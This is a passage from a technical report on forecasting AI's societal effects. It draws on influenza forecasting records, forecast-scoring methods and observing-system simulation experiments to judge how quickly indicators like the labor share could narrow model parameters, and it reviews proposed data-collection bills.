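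Something similar could happen with the labor share. These four models predict the same loss when pull is 2, but one is past the runaway threshold.

| Explanation | $k$ | Net effect of other causes | Loss at $p = 2$ | Loss at $p = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull alone | 0.19 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Pull and offshoring | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.66 |
| Other causes alone | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Strong pull, partly offset by a shortage of workers | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.38 | 0.88 |

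While pull stays at 2, the labor share cannot change the models' weights. If the analyst starts with equal weights, the combined probability of being past the threshold is 25% after one year and still 25% after fifty. This figure only reflects the starting assumption, though it could be mistaken for a result.

If pull rose to 4, the forecasts would diverge, and telling the fourth model from the second would take about 20 quarters on average. Until pull changes or outside evidence arrives, publishing each model's $k$ separately is more informative than publishing the average.

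## Testing forecasts against outcomes: the record of influenza forecasting

Publishing forecasts before the outcome is known and scoring them afterwards is a harder test than checking a filter's innovations. Influenza forecasters have done this since the winter of 2012–13, at first with an ensemble filter much like the one described earlier. The spread of influenza depends on how people mix, travel and seek treatment, and influenza forecasting is the best-documented case of data assimilation in a model that involves human behavior as well as disease.

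### A weather forecaster's filter for influenza

Shaman and Karspeck (2012), in *Forecasting seasonal outbreaks of influenza*, described the original system. According to UCAR's *Flu outbreaks predicted with weather forecast techniques*, it grew out of a conversation in which Karspeck recommended data assimilation techniques from weather forecasting. The model divides a city's population $N$ into $S$ susceptible people, $I$ infected people and the rest, who are immune:

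$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \frac{N-S-I}{L} - \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \alpha, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{\beta I S}{N} - \frac{I}{D} + \alpha$$

Immunity lasts $L$ on average and infection lasts $D$. Travelers bring in new cases at the rate $\alpha$, and $\beta$ is the contact rate. It equals $R_0/D$, where $R_0$ is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. $R_0$ changes with the humidity $q$, because the influenza virus survives better in dry air:

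$$R_0 = R_{\min} + (R_{\max} - R_{\min})\,e^{-180q}$$

For example, if one case can infect between 1 and 3 people on average, it would infect about 2.2 on a winter day with 3 grams of water vapor per kilogram of air, and about 1.2 on a summer day with 14 grams.

With two states and four unknown parameters, the model is about as small as the model of labor share and political pull. Shaman and Karspeck corrected it every week with an ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, a deterministic version of the ensemble filter, using data from Google Flu Trends, which estimated from internet searches how many people were seeing doctors for influenza-like illness. In tests on past winters in New York City, the filter could predict the week of the peak more than seven weeks ahead, and it was more accurate when the ensemble members' predictions were closer together. But Shaman and Karspeck already knew how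 those winters had turned out when they designed the test.

### The first live season

In *Real-Time Influenza Forecasts during the 2012–2013 Season*, Shaman, Karspeck and colleagues (2013) reported the results of running the system live for 108 American cities. They multiplied Google's figures by the share of patients in each region who tested positive for influenza, which removed much of the illness caused by other viruses. Each week they ran 150 ensembles of 200 members for every city. They counted a forecast as accurate if the ensemble's most common peak week was within one week of the observed peak.

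| Date of forecast | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2012 | 18.5% |
| 14 December | 32.0% |
| 28 December | 56.7% |
| 4 January 2013 | 63.1% |
| 18 January | 66.3% |
| 8 February | 73.9% |

The accuracy for 4 January is the most impressive, because most cities had not yet peaked. It was almost twice that of the best method based on past seasons. By February most cities had peaked, so the forecasts mainly had to identify peaks that had already occurred. They often failed to do so at the right time, and too many placed the peak in the past while the observed figures were still rising.

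The averages also combine cities with very different results. In New York, 86% of the ensembles were accurate in the first week and all of them from the second week on. In Chicago, Dallas, Houston and Phoenix, none was accurate in any of the twelve weeks. The 150 ensembles for a city usually succeeded or failed together, so they amount to far fewer than 150 separate tests.

The spread of the ensemble helped identify which forecasts to trust. Shaman and colleagues ran the system on seven earlier seasons and recorded how often forecasts with a given spread and lead time had been right. When the filter predicted a peak about five weeks ahead and the log variance of its predicted peak weeks was 2, it was right about half the time in 2012–13, slightly more often than in the earlier seasons. Forecasts of a peak seven to nine weeks ahead were much more accurate than they had been in those seasons,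 while forecasts of a peak one to three weeks ahead were more or less accurate than before, depending on the spread.

This calibration worked best when it pooled all the cities, because seven seasons in one city were too few to calibrate that city's forecasts. In the earlier seasons, spread was strongly related to accuracy in Chicago but not in New York. A modeler who relied on each city's own record would therefore have trusted narrow forecasts more for Chicago than for New York, but the live forecasts failed in Chicago and succeeded in New York.

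### When Google's searches stopped tracking influenza

Google built Google Flu Trends by comparing 50 million common search queries with reports from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and keeping the 45 that matched best, according to *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance. The system was appealing because its estimates appeared one to two weeks before the CDC's.

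Google's model then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, as *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* recounts. That September, Google introduced a replacement built using data from the start of the pandemic, which Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) evaluated in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*. In 2012–13 the service instead greatly overestimated the size of the season and put the national peak three weeks late. A common explanation is that heavy news coverage led people to search for influenza whether or not they had it. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

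Shaman and colleagues' filter converted Google's figures into infections by a fixed rule. For 17 of the 108 cities, the rule gave more infections during the season than the city had inhabitants. The model could not reproduce those totals however its parameters were adjusted, and forecasts tended to be less accurate in cities with higher totals.

The forecasts could still score well, because the same Google-based figures were both the input and the outcome. Shaman and colleagues also ran the model for ten large regions, for which the CDC published its own estimates of illness. In nine of the ten, the Google-based series peaked one to four weeks later than the CDC-based one. A forecast could predict the Google peak correctly and still be up to four weeks late for the CDC peak. If lobbying expenditure stopped tracking political pull, a filter could likewise predict lobbying reports well while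 its estimates of that pull became inaccurate.

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, argue that Google Flu Trends' errors were largely avoidable and that regular recalibration against the CDC's reports would have corrected most of them. A modeler can build such recalibration into a filter by treating the ratio between a fast indicator and a slower, more reliable one as a state that drifts. For example, an AI company's usage data might arrive every quarter and a good survey of reliance once a year. If the ratio between them drifts randomly by 10% a quarter, the error from drift grows to about $\sqrt{4} \times 10\% = 20\%$ by the next survey. Between surveys, the modeler could use the usage data to detect only changes in reliance considerably larger than that.

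### FluSight and the forecast hubs

In the early 2010s, many groups published influenza forecasts months or years after the season. They used different targets and measures of success, so nobody could compare the forecasts. The CDC responded with a forecasting challenge for the 2013–14 season. The challenge, now called FluSight, has run every season since except 2020–21, according to *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report. Shaman's group won the first challenge, according to Columbia University's *Influenza Forecast*.

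The current format leaves forecasters little room to choose a test that favors them. Every team forecasts weekly hospital admissions with laboratory-confirmed influenza for the current week and the next three. Teams submit on a fixed weekly schedule, and the forecasts are public. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* describes the 2024–25 season, when each forecast consisted of 23 quantiles for each of 53 locations. A quantile is a value that the outcome should fall below with a stated probability, so the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles bound a 95% interval.

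The organizers add two forecasts of their own. The baseline predicts no change from the latest week, with a spread based on past weekly changes. The ensemble takes the median of all the teams' values for each quantile. (This ensemble combines different models, whereas a filter's ensemble consists of runs of one model.)

### Scoring a forecast

FluSight scores forecasts with the weighted interval score, which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, recommended for forecasts given as intervals. Suppose a forecast has a median $m$ and $J$ intervals, and the outcome is $y$. With the usual weights, the formula in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* simplifies to

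$$\text{WIS} = \frac{1}{J+\frac12}\left(\frac{|y-m|}{2} + \sum_{j=1}^{J}\left[\frac{\alpha_j}{2}\,(u_j-l_j) + d_j\right]\right)$$

Interval $j$ runs from $l_j$ to $u_j$, and $\alpha_j$ is the probability that the outcome falls outside it, 0.5 for a 50% interval and 0.05 for a 95% interval. The distance $d_j$ is how far outside the interval the outcome falls, or zero if it falls inside. Lower scores are better. If a forecast has no intervals, its score is the absolute error.

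Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model forecasts a labor share of 53.0%, with a 50% interval from 52.7 to 53.3 and a 95% interval from 52.2 to 53.8, and that the published figure is 52.5%. The median is off by 0.5 points and contributes 0.25. The 50% interval contributes $0.25 \times 0.6 = 0.15$ for its width and 0.20 for the miss. The 95% interval contains the outcome and contributes $0.025 \times 1.6 = 0.04$. The score is

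$$\frac{0.25 + 0.35 + 0.04}{2.5} \approx 0.26$$

The table compares this forecast with a more confident one that has the same median.

| 50% interval | 95% interval | Score if the outcome is 53.0% | Score if the outcome is 52.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.7–53.3 | 52.2–53.8 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| 52.9–53.1 | 52.7–53.3 | 0.03 | 0.37 |

A narrow interval improves the score slightly when the forecast is right but worsens it much more when the forecast is wrong. On average, forecasters score best by reporting what they actually believe, without exaggerating or hiding their uncertainty.

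Evaluators also check coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast interval. Good coverage alone is weak evidence of skill, because a forecaster could achieve it by giving the same very wide range every week.

### What the hubs found

Influenza models often fail to beat a no-change baseline. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that only 6 of 23 models did so in 2021–22, and 12 of 18 did in 2022–23. The combined ensemble ranked second in 2021–22 and fifth in 2022–23. Ranking high in both seasons makes it useful, because nobody knows in advance which single model will come first.

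*Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) gives results for three seasons. The table shows average scores for states and territories, measured in hospital admissions, and the coverage of 95% intervals.

| Season | Ensemble score | Baseline score | Ensemble coverage | Baseline coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (to February) | 62 | 85 | 81% | 68% |
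| 2023–24 | 43 | 57 | 92% | 86% |
| 2024–25 | 75 | 125 | 91% | 78% |

The ensemble's score was 25–40% lower than the baseline's. But its intervals were too narrow in every season, and in 2022–23 outcomes fell outside them almost four times as often as they should have.

Frutos and colleagues also tested whether giving more weight to recently successful models would improve the ensemble. It often did, but the best weighting method changed from season to season. For national admissions in 2022–23, one weighted average, with weights based on six weeks of results, scored 3.6 times worse than the unweighted median and 2.5 times worse than the no-change baseline. The researchers suggest keeping the unweighted median until one method performs best more consistently. A group forecasting the labor share would need a year and a half to collect six quarterly results, so it should probably start with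 equal weights too.

Forecasts tend to be worst when people need them most. In *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*, short-term forecasts did best at the quiet start and end of the season and worst around the peak. In the evaluation of the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons, even the ensemble did poorly during rapid change.

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched in April 2020, used the same format on a larger scale. By May 2022 it held 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* found that forecasts of deaths from every method became less accurate at longer horizons, and that only the ensemble beat the baseline in every location.

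*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* points out that forecasts of cases should be more useful than forecasts of deaths, because infections show up sooner in case reports. But cases are harder to forecast. Forecasters of deaths can see a change in trend coming in the case reports, while forecasters of cases have less warning. Frutos and colleagues note that individual models' performance on cases varied from week to week, which made weighting models by past success less effective than it was for deaths.

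### A protocol for quarterly indicators

Most of this procedure would transfer to a model of AI's effects:

1. **Fix the targets.** Before the first forecast, name the series, the horizons and the release that will count as the outcome, for example the first published labor share for nonfarm business, one, two and four quarters ahead.
2. **Register each forecast.** Deposit the quantiles, code and data vintage with an independent archive before the figure comes out.
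3. **Publish baselines alongside it.** One should predict no change and another should extend the recent trend.
4. **Score every forecast.** Report the weighted interval score and coverage for each horizon, including quarters in which the model did badly.
5. **Compare with an independent series.** Check forecasts of lobbying expenditure against a separate measure of political pull, such as personnel moves, in case the two drift apart.

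Registering a forecast requires an independent record of its date. Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch put their forecast of 14 December 2012, *Week 49 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2012), in a public archive before influenza had peaked in most cities. They did the same with later forecasts, including *Week 52 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season* (2013). Copies of both now have 2021 dates on the first page, probably because software inserted the current date when it rebuilt the files. The archive's log is therefore better evidence of a forecast's date than the date printed on it.

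Data revisions can distort forecast scores. In May 2026 the labor share for the first quarter was estimated at 54.1%, so a no-change forecast for the second quarter would have missed the first published figure of 52.9% by 1.2 points. By August the first-quarter estimate had been revised down to 53.6%, so only 0.7 points of the miss reflected a change in the labor share. The other 0.5 came from the revision. Scoring each forecast against both the first release and a version from, say, two years later would show how much of the error came from revisions.

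### Four outcomes a year

The largest difference between forecasting influenza and forecasting AI's effects is that influenza forecasts can be tested much more often. Frutos and colleagues compared ensembles over 21 weeks of the 2024–25 season in 53 locations, which gives about 1,100 outcomes at each forecast horizon. These outcomes are not independent, because neighboring states tend to have outbreaks at similar times. But even if outbreaks had followed the same course in every location, one winter would have provided 21 outcomes, about as many as five years of quarterly labor share figures.

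Overconfidence would therefore take years to detect. Suppose that a model's 95% intervals contain only 80% of outcomes, about the same share as the FluSight ensemble's in 2022–23, and that its misses are independent. After two years, an analyst who treated two or more misses in eight quarters as a warning would catch the overconfident model only half the time and would wrongly flag a well-calibrated one 6% of the time. After ten years, a threshold of five or more misses in forty quarters would catch the overconfident model 92% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 5%.

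Showing that a model beats the baseline would also take years. If pull is 2 and $k$ is 0.14, pull removes 0.28 points from the labor share each quarter. Suppose that none of the loss returns, that the model forecasts the effect perfectly and that noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The typical error is then 0.40 points for the model and 0.49 for a no-change forecast. It would take about 33 quarters for the gap between their average squared errors to reach two standard errors. A baseline that extended the trend would forecast the same steady decline, so the model might never beat it.

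Forecasting further ahead doesn't solve the problem. In the two-variable model with pull steady at 2, an error of 0.05 in $k$ shifts a one-quarter forecast by 0.1 points and a five-year forecast by almost 0.9. But noise also accumulates, to about 0.9 points over five years. A single five-year forecast therefore tests $k$ about four times as sharply as a one-quarter forecast, but slightly less sharply than twenty quarterly forecasts together over the same period.

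Forecasting several countries would add test cases, as adding cities did for influenza. But influenza spreads in much the same way in Boston and Seattle, while the coupling between corporate lobbying and wages may differ greatly between the United States and Germany. Pooling results across countries would help only to the extent that their couplings are similar.

### Where the analogy breaks down

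Influenza comes back every winter, so Shaman and colleagues could calibrate their live forecasts on seven earlier seasons. They left out the two seasons that included the 2009 pandemic because they wanted to predict ordinary influenza. AI's effects on society have no earlier season to calibrate on, so that pandemic, which Google's model missed, is a closer comparison than an ordinary winter. Trials on older changes, such as the spread of industrial robots, would test the software and the scoring but provide only weak evidence about $k$.

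Good forecasts also don't show that a model has the right mechanism. The humidity term was the most distinctive part of the influenza model, but the regional forecasts were still reliable when Shaman and colleagues dropped it and let the filter estimate $R_0$ directly. The forecasts' success was therefore little evidence for the effect of humidity, which is supported by separate laboratory studies. The model also assumed a single strain when four were circulating, and the filter's parameter estimates often looked slightly too high, perhaps because they were compensating for the missing strains. This mattered little for predicting the peak week, but a similar bias in $k$ would matter for policy.

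Published forecasts can change what they predict. This risk was small in 2012–13 because Shaman and colleagues sent their forecasts to the CDC each week and did not expect officials to act on them. But news coverage of influenza distorted the season's data by changing what people searched for. Heavy coverage of AI firms' influence could similarly change how companies report their lobbying or how people answer surveys about AI, even if the firms' influence and people's reliance on AI stayed the same.

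If people act on a forecast, a correct model can look wrong. Suppose a group publishes a forecast loss of 0.28 points, based on a pull of 2 and a $k$ of 0.14, and the resulting outcry halves AI firms' pull. The expected loss is then 0.14 points, so the forecast was too high even though $k$ was right. The group can allow for this by registering a conditional forecast, in this case a loss of 0.14 points for each unit of pull, and applying it to the pull that actually occurs. It has to register the formula in advance, because otherwise it could blame any failure on a change in policy. It also needs a good measure of pull. Another option is to keep some forecasts sealed until the outcome is known, which prevents a reaction but also means those forecasts can't warn anyone.

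### Expert forecasts of AI

The closest existing record for AI comes from people rather than filters. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel that surveys experts about the future of AI. Their answers are dated probabilities, so anyone can score them once the outcomes are known. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* applied the weighted interval score to people's forecasts, so a group could ask such a panel to forecast the next labor share figure and compare its answer directly with the filter's.

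A panel's record has limits similar to those of the quarterly data. Each question has only one outcome, however many experts answer it, and forecasts about the 2030s can't be scored yet. Experts who read the same news are also likely to make the same mistakes. A forecast that the labor share will fall to 50% doesn't show how much of the fall the expert attributes to lobbying, offshoring or inflation.

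The record could still improve the prior for $k$, which has to rely partly on expert judgment. Suppose that, on questions with known outcomes, a panel's 80% intervals had contained the answer only half the time. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the intervals were too narrow by a factor of

$$\frac{1.28}{0.67} \approx 1.9$$

A modeler who took a standard deviation of 0.10 for $k$ from the same experts should then widen it to about 0.19. This assumes that the experts are as overconfident about $k$ as about the questions already settled. They may well be more overconfident about $k$, because nobody will ever publish its true value for them to learn from.

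## Using simulated data to decide which indicators to collect

After ten years of quarterly forecasts, the range for $k$ would still be wide. A new indicator might narrow it sooner, but a statistical series takes years to set up and more years to evaluate. Weather agencies face the same problem with satellites. Before a satellite is built, they estimate its value by running an observing system simulation experiment, in which a computer model stands in for the real atmosphere.

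### How the experiment works

Hoffman and Atlas (2016), in *Future Observing System Simulation Experiments*, describe a method that dates from the early 1980s:

1. **Make a nature run.** Run a detailed model for a long period and treat the result as the true atmosphere.
2. **Draw artificial observations.** Read off what existing instruments and the proposed one would have measured, with realistic gaps and errors.
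3. **Assimilate them into a different model.** Do this once with the proposed instrument and once without it.
4. **Compare both results with the nature run.** The difference in accuracy is the instrument's estimated value.

The fourth step is impossible with real data, because nobody knows the exact state of the real atmosphere. These experiments mainly require computing time. One nature run that Hoffman and Atlas describe covers two years on a 7-kilometer grid and took just over 75 days to produce.

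Wind measurements from space were simulated long before a real instrument made them. In experiments from 1985, simulated wind profiles corrected a model's errors better than temperature data did. The average gain in the Northern Hemisphere was modest, but forecasts of weather systems over the United States improved significantly in about 10% of cases. The European satellite Aeolus later measured such winds. Its errors were larger than expected before launch, but its data still improved forecasts, according to *The NWP impact of Aeolus Level-2B winds at ECMWF*. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) reported that the gain was up to 1–2% for wind, temperature and humidity in the lower stratosphere, and that it shrank as the instrument degraded.

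### A better national figure or ten regional ones

For the two-variable model, a short calculation can replace the full experiment. The calculation keeps pull at 2 and splits the noise variance of 0.16 equally between observation error and process noise, although recent revisions to the labor share suggest a larger observation error. As before, reducing the standard deviation of $k$ to 0.02 requires 2,400 units of precision on top of the prior, and each quarter adds $2^2$ divided by the noise variance.

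| Data | Noise variance | Precision per quarter | Quarters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| National labor share as it is | 0.08 + 0.08 | 25 | 96 |
| Standard deviation of observation error halved | 0.08 + 0.02 | 40 | 60 |
| No observation error | 0.08 | 50 | 48 |
| Ten regions with independent noise | 0.64 each | 62.5 | 39 |

Even a national statistic measured without error would take 12 years, because the labor share would still move for reasons outside the model. Each regional figure is much noisier than the national one, but there are ten of them every quarter, and independent noise averages out.

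The last row is too optimistic, though. If the national figure is the average of the regions and their noise is independent, the national noise variance should be 0.064, not 0.16. It is probably higher because inflation, recessions and federal tax changes affect every region at once. If the noise in any two regions has a correlation of one sixth, the average has a variance of exactly 0.16, and ten regions with the same pull again need 96 quarters. Adding more such regions would never bring the time below 64 quarters.

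Regions become much more useful if they differ in pull. AI firms may lobby harder in some state capitals than in others, for example. Suppose that pull is 1 in five regions and 3 in the other five, so that the average is still 2. A shared shock then moves both groups equally and drops out of the difference between them. With the same correlation, this comparison adds

$$\frac{\sum_i (p_i-2)^2}{0.64 \times \frac{5}{6}} = \frac{10}{0.533} \approx 18.75$$

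units of precision per quarter to the 25 from the average, and the time falls to 55 quarters. That is slightly longer than with a perfect national figure, which makes the two look like close competitors.

### Why the nature run needs a different model

These calculations assume that the two-variable model is correct, which is the same as using one model both to simulate the truth and to assimilate the data. Meteorologists call this an identical twin experiment. Hoffman and Atlas report that it was common before the 1980s and typically made new instruments look too good. The assimilation model in such an experiment has no structural errors, so every improvement in the data improves the estimate.

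The next table gives the typical error in $k$ after forty quarters when the true value is 0.14. In the last column, the nature run also contains the missing cause from an earlier section, which lowers the labor share by 0.1 points every quarter in every region but has no term in the filter.

| Data | Error with an identical twin | Error with a missing cause |
|---|---|---|
| National labor share as it is | 0.029 | 0.051 |
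| National labor share without observation error | 0.021 | 0.050 |
| Ten regions with pulls of 1 and 3 | 0.023 | 0.034 |

In the identical-twin experiment, the perfect national statistic is more useful than the regional data and cuts the error by about a quarter. When the filter's model is missing a cause, the national statistic cuts the error by only 1%, because more exact readings make the filter reach the wrong value of 0.19 sooner. The regional data cut the error by a third in that case, because a cause that affects every region equally doesn't change the difference between them.

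But this result depends on the nature run too. If the missing cause took 0.05 points in regions with low pull and 0.15 in those with high pull, the regional comparison would also point to 0.19. That could easily happen if, for example, AI firms lobbied hardest in states that were also losing factories. A modeler should therefore try several nature runs, such as one for each rival explanation that fits the labor share data, and prefer an indicator that helps in most of them. It would also help if somebody other than the filter's designer wrote the nature runs.

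Hoffman and Atlas want the two models to differ as a forecast model differs from the real atmosphere. They check this by comparing how fast forecast errors grow in the simulation and in reality. In their new system, the forecast model predicted the simulated atmosphere somewhat better than the real one, but they judged the gap too small to cause a twin problem. *Predictability of climate tipping focusing on the internal variability* (2024) applies the method to a system with thresholds, which makes it a close precedent for a model with a runaway loop. Its assimilation model deliberately lacks some of the information in the true model.

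### Calibrating the experiment by withholding data

Analysts can check a simulation experiment against a test on real data. They withhold an existing instrument from the real forecasting system and measure how much the forecasts get worse, then do the same in the simulation. If the simulated forecasts get worse by twice as much, analysts can halve the simulation's estimate of a proposed instrument's benefit.

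Analysts can also adjust the artificial observation errors until the variance of the simulated innovations matches that of the real ones. If error-free artificial labor share figures produced innovations with a variance of 0.12, and real figures produced innovations with a variance of 0.20, the analyst would add errors with a variance of 0.08. Hoffman and Atlas warn against correcting the average innovation in the same way, because the analyst could mistake a bias in the forecast model for a bias in the instrument.

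In withholding tests, removing a data source sometimes improves the estimates. In *FuXiWeather2* (2026), removing a satellite instrument from a machine learning system usually made its estimates of the atmosphere worse, but removing some instruments improved its estimates of certain variables. One possible reason is that the system gave those instruments more weight than their errors justified.

The value of an observation also depends on the system that uses it. Zeng, Atlas and colleagues (2020) report in *Use of Observing System Simulation Experiments in the United States* that in 2018, satellite readings affected by cloud and rain had no measurable effect on forecasts at the main US center but were the most valuable source of observations at the European Centre. *On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (2023) adds that simulation experiments reflect current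 assimilation methods and don't predict what better ones could do with the same data. Regional data would likewise have no value to a filter that used only the average of ten regions.

Calibration would be weaker for a model of society. An analyst could withhold lobbying reports from a filter run on real data and see whether its forecasts of the labor share got worse, but not whether its estimate of $k$ did, because nobody knows the true $k$. Forecasts one quarter ahead hardly depend on $k$, so the calibration would mostly check the assumed noise.

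### Cheaper measures of an observation's worth

A full experiment needs a nature run and two assimilation runs for every candidate. Some simpler measures use a filter that is already running.

Expected reduction in variance is the easiest for a small model. For a single reading, the fraction of the variance of $k$ that it should remove is

$$u = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(k,\hat y)^2}{\left(\operatorname{Var}(\hat y)+R\right)\operatorname{Var}(k)} = \frac{0.02^2}{(0.04+0.16)\times 0.01} = 0.2$$

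where $\hat y$ is the predicted reading and $R$ is the noise variance. The numbers come from the first update of $k$, which did reduce its variance from 0.010 to 0.008. Without observation error, the fraction would be a third. The formula needs no actual reading, so it works for data that nobody has collected yet.

Pei, Teng and colleagues (2021), in *Optimizing respiratory virus surveillance networks using uncertainty propagation*, used this formula to choose where to monitor influenza. Their model linked 35 US states through commuting, so a reading in one state also reduced the uncertainty in others. In tests on nine past seasons, the states they selected mostly gave better one-week forecasts than the states with the most people or the most commuters. For a test with 3,108 counties, they used a simpler rule that favors places with many more people than their neighbors. Forecasts hardly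 improved once 10% of counties were reporting. This result may be too optimistic because the same model simulated the county outbreaks and made the forecasts.

Both tests favored sites spread across the country, because neighboring sites provide mostly the same information. Scarpino, Dimitrov and Meyers (2012), in *Optimizing Provider Recruitment for Influenza Surveillance Networks*, also avoided redundant sites, and expected their design for Texas to outperform the existing network while using far fewer clinics and doctors. For the labor share, data from five states with different levels of lobbying might be more useful than data from twenty similar states.

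Scoring indicators one at a time can also undervalue those that are more informative in combination. If the priors for $k$ and pull are independent, a first lobbying report has no covariance with $k$, so its score for $k$ is zero. But the labor share can determine only the product $km$ unless pull is also measured. An analyst should therefore score combinations of indicators as well as single ones.

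For large models, analysts can use the spread of an ensemble instead of a formula. Harnisch, Healy and colleagues (2013), in *Scaling of GNSS radio occultation impact with observation number*, studied a technique that measures how the atmosphere bends signals from navigation satellites. The technique supplied about 2,500 profiles a day at the time. They added between 2,000 and 128,000 simulated profiles a day to real observations of other kinds and recorded how far the ensemble's spread fell. Where the measurements mattered most, 16,000 profiles a day gave about half the benefit of 128,000.

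Harnisch and colleagues found no point at which extra profiles stopped helping, but they explain that their method could not have found one. The spread depends on the errors the analyst assumes, not the actual errors, and adding readings with independent errors always reduces it. The calculation of 39 quarters for ten independent regions has the same weakness.

Two other measures evaluate readings that have already arrived. Ensemble sensitivity uses the way the ensemble members vary together to estimate how much each reading improved or worsened a later forecast. The adjoint method makes the same estimate by tracing the forecast error backward through a linearized version of the model. Zeng and colleagues say the linearization limits the method to forecasts of a day or two.

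In the first worked example, the filter forecast a labor share of 53.5%, received a reading of 52.9% and moved to 53.2%. The reading reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.04 if the next figure is 53.0%, but raises it from 0.01 to 0.16 if the next figure is 53.6%. Zeng and colleagues report that researchers at the University of Maryland greatly improved forecasts by deleting the most harmful readings, for example the worst 10%. But with four labor share figures a year, a harmful reading is more likely to be bad luck than a bad measurement, and deleting it might remove the first sign of a real change.

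### Narrowing a parameter and changing a decision

An indicator can make $k$ more certain without affecting anything that anyone does. Suppose that a government will limit AI firms' lobbying if the probability that the loop is past its threshold exceeds 10%. The standard deviation of $k$ is now 0.04, and a proposed indicator would cut it to 0.02. Before the data arrive, the standard deviation of the coming change in the estimate is

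$$\sqrt{0.04^2 - 0.02^2} \approx 0.035$$

The new estimate has to exceed about 0.174 to trigger the policy. If the current estimate is 0.14, the chance of that is about one in six. If it is 0.05, the chance is about 1 in 6,000. The indicator reduces the variance by the same amount in both cases, but in the second it would almost certainly not change the decision. It would also not help with this decision if the government had already decided, for other reasons, to limit lobbying.

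Weather agencies have used simulation experiments to decide which data to collect. Zeng and colleagues describe a proposal that would have required NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to spend $150 million each on one type of data. The two agencies ran a joint experiment and concluded that buying the data was not in the national interest, because the data could not meet the minimum requirements for improving forecasts. Zeng and colleagues also recommend judging observations by their effects on lives and property, since most experiments treat every place and time as equally important.

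For AI's effects, the best indicator to collect depends on whether the policy being considered acts on $m$, as limits on lobbying would, or on $k$, as labor protections would.

### Candidate measurements

**Regional labor share** is probably the cheapest indicator to collect, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis already publishes output and employee compensation by state. The main legal limit is that agencies can't publish figures that would reveal a single company's accounts. Measuring political influence in each state is harder, because states have their own lobbying disclosure laws and someone would have to make the reports comparable.

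**Audited usage logs** could show where and how people use AI. The Workforce Transparency Act, a Senate bill from Mark Warner and Ted Budd, would have the Labor Department collect data from companies and public bodies on how AI use varies by task, by region and over time (Hampton Roads Messenger, *Warner, Budd Introduce Bill to Study AI Impact, Guide Lawmakers*). The regional data would help show which states' workers are most exposed to replacement by AI.

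But participation would be voluntary, and FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* reports that agencies could not hold a refusal against a company. The Labor Department could go to court over knowing and willful misrepresentation, but that is a weaker check than regular audits. Companies would also have to anonymize and aggregate their data, which protects privacy but makes it impossible to track one person's growing dependence on AI. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI support the bill.

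**Repeated panels on reliance** would survey the same people every year about their reliance on AI. If 10% of 2,000 respondents rely on AI, the change between two separate samples has a standard error of 0.95 points. If the same people answer twice and their answers have a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls to 0.42 points. Separate samples would need 10,000 people each to match that. A panel could also show whether people trust chatbots before they start using them or only afterwards. The main expense would be keeping people in the panel, and the results would be biased if heavy users of AI dropped out more often.

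Hampton Roads Messenger's *Bipartisan Senators Push for Federal Data on AI* reports that a group of senators has asked federal agencies to add AI questions to the National Longitudinal Survey, which follows the same people for years, and AI supplements to the monthly Current Population Survey. Adding questions to an existing survey should cost much less than starting a new one. But the senators asked about jobs, so the surveys would still lack questions about relying on AI for information.

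**Fuller lobbying disclosure** rules could require a single accounting method, a separate amount for each issue, and reports of trade associations' AI-related spending. Companies already keep most of these records, so the cost would be modest. But Congress would have to amend the Lobbying Disclosure Act, the companies could lobby against the change, and rules that exposed the donors behind political groups could face a First Amendment challenge.

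**Employer reports on AI and jobs** have advanced furthest. New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in June 2026. National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026) reports that the bill would require publicly traded companies and any business with more than 50 employees to estimate each year how many workers they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many positions they had left unfilled. Fines for failing to report could reach $500 a day, or about $180,000 a year, which a large company could easily afford. In late August the bill's sponsor was still calling on Governor Kathy Hochul to sign it, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026).

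An earlier version of the bill would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Dropping the tax probably made the reports more reliable, because the tax would have given companies a direct financial reason to undercount. According to Maruccia's *A new bipartisan bill would force companies to reveal*, the federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs every quarter. Quarterly reports would fit the model better than yearly ones. But experts in Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) expect that AI may change people's tasks more than it causes mass unemployment, and layoff counts would not measure changes in tasks.

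The costs in this table are rough judgments.

| Candidate | What it would add | Cost | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional labor share | A better estimate of $k$, if pull differs between regions | Low | Measuring pull in each state |
| Audited usage logs | Where and how people use AI | High | Privacy, trade secrets and voluntary participation |
| Repeated panels on reliance | The couplings between reliance and the other states | Medium | Keeping people in the panel |
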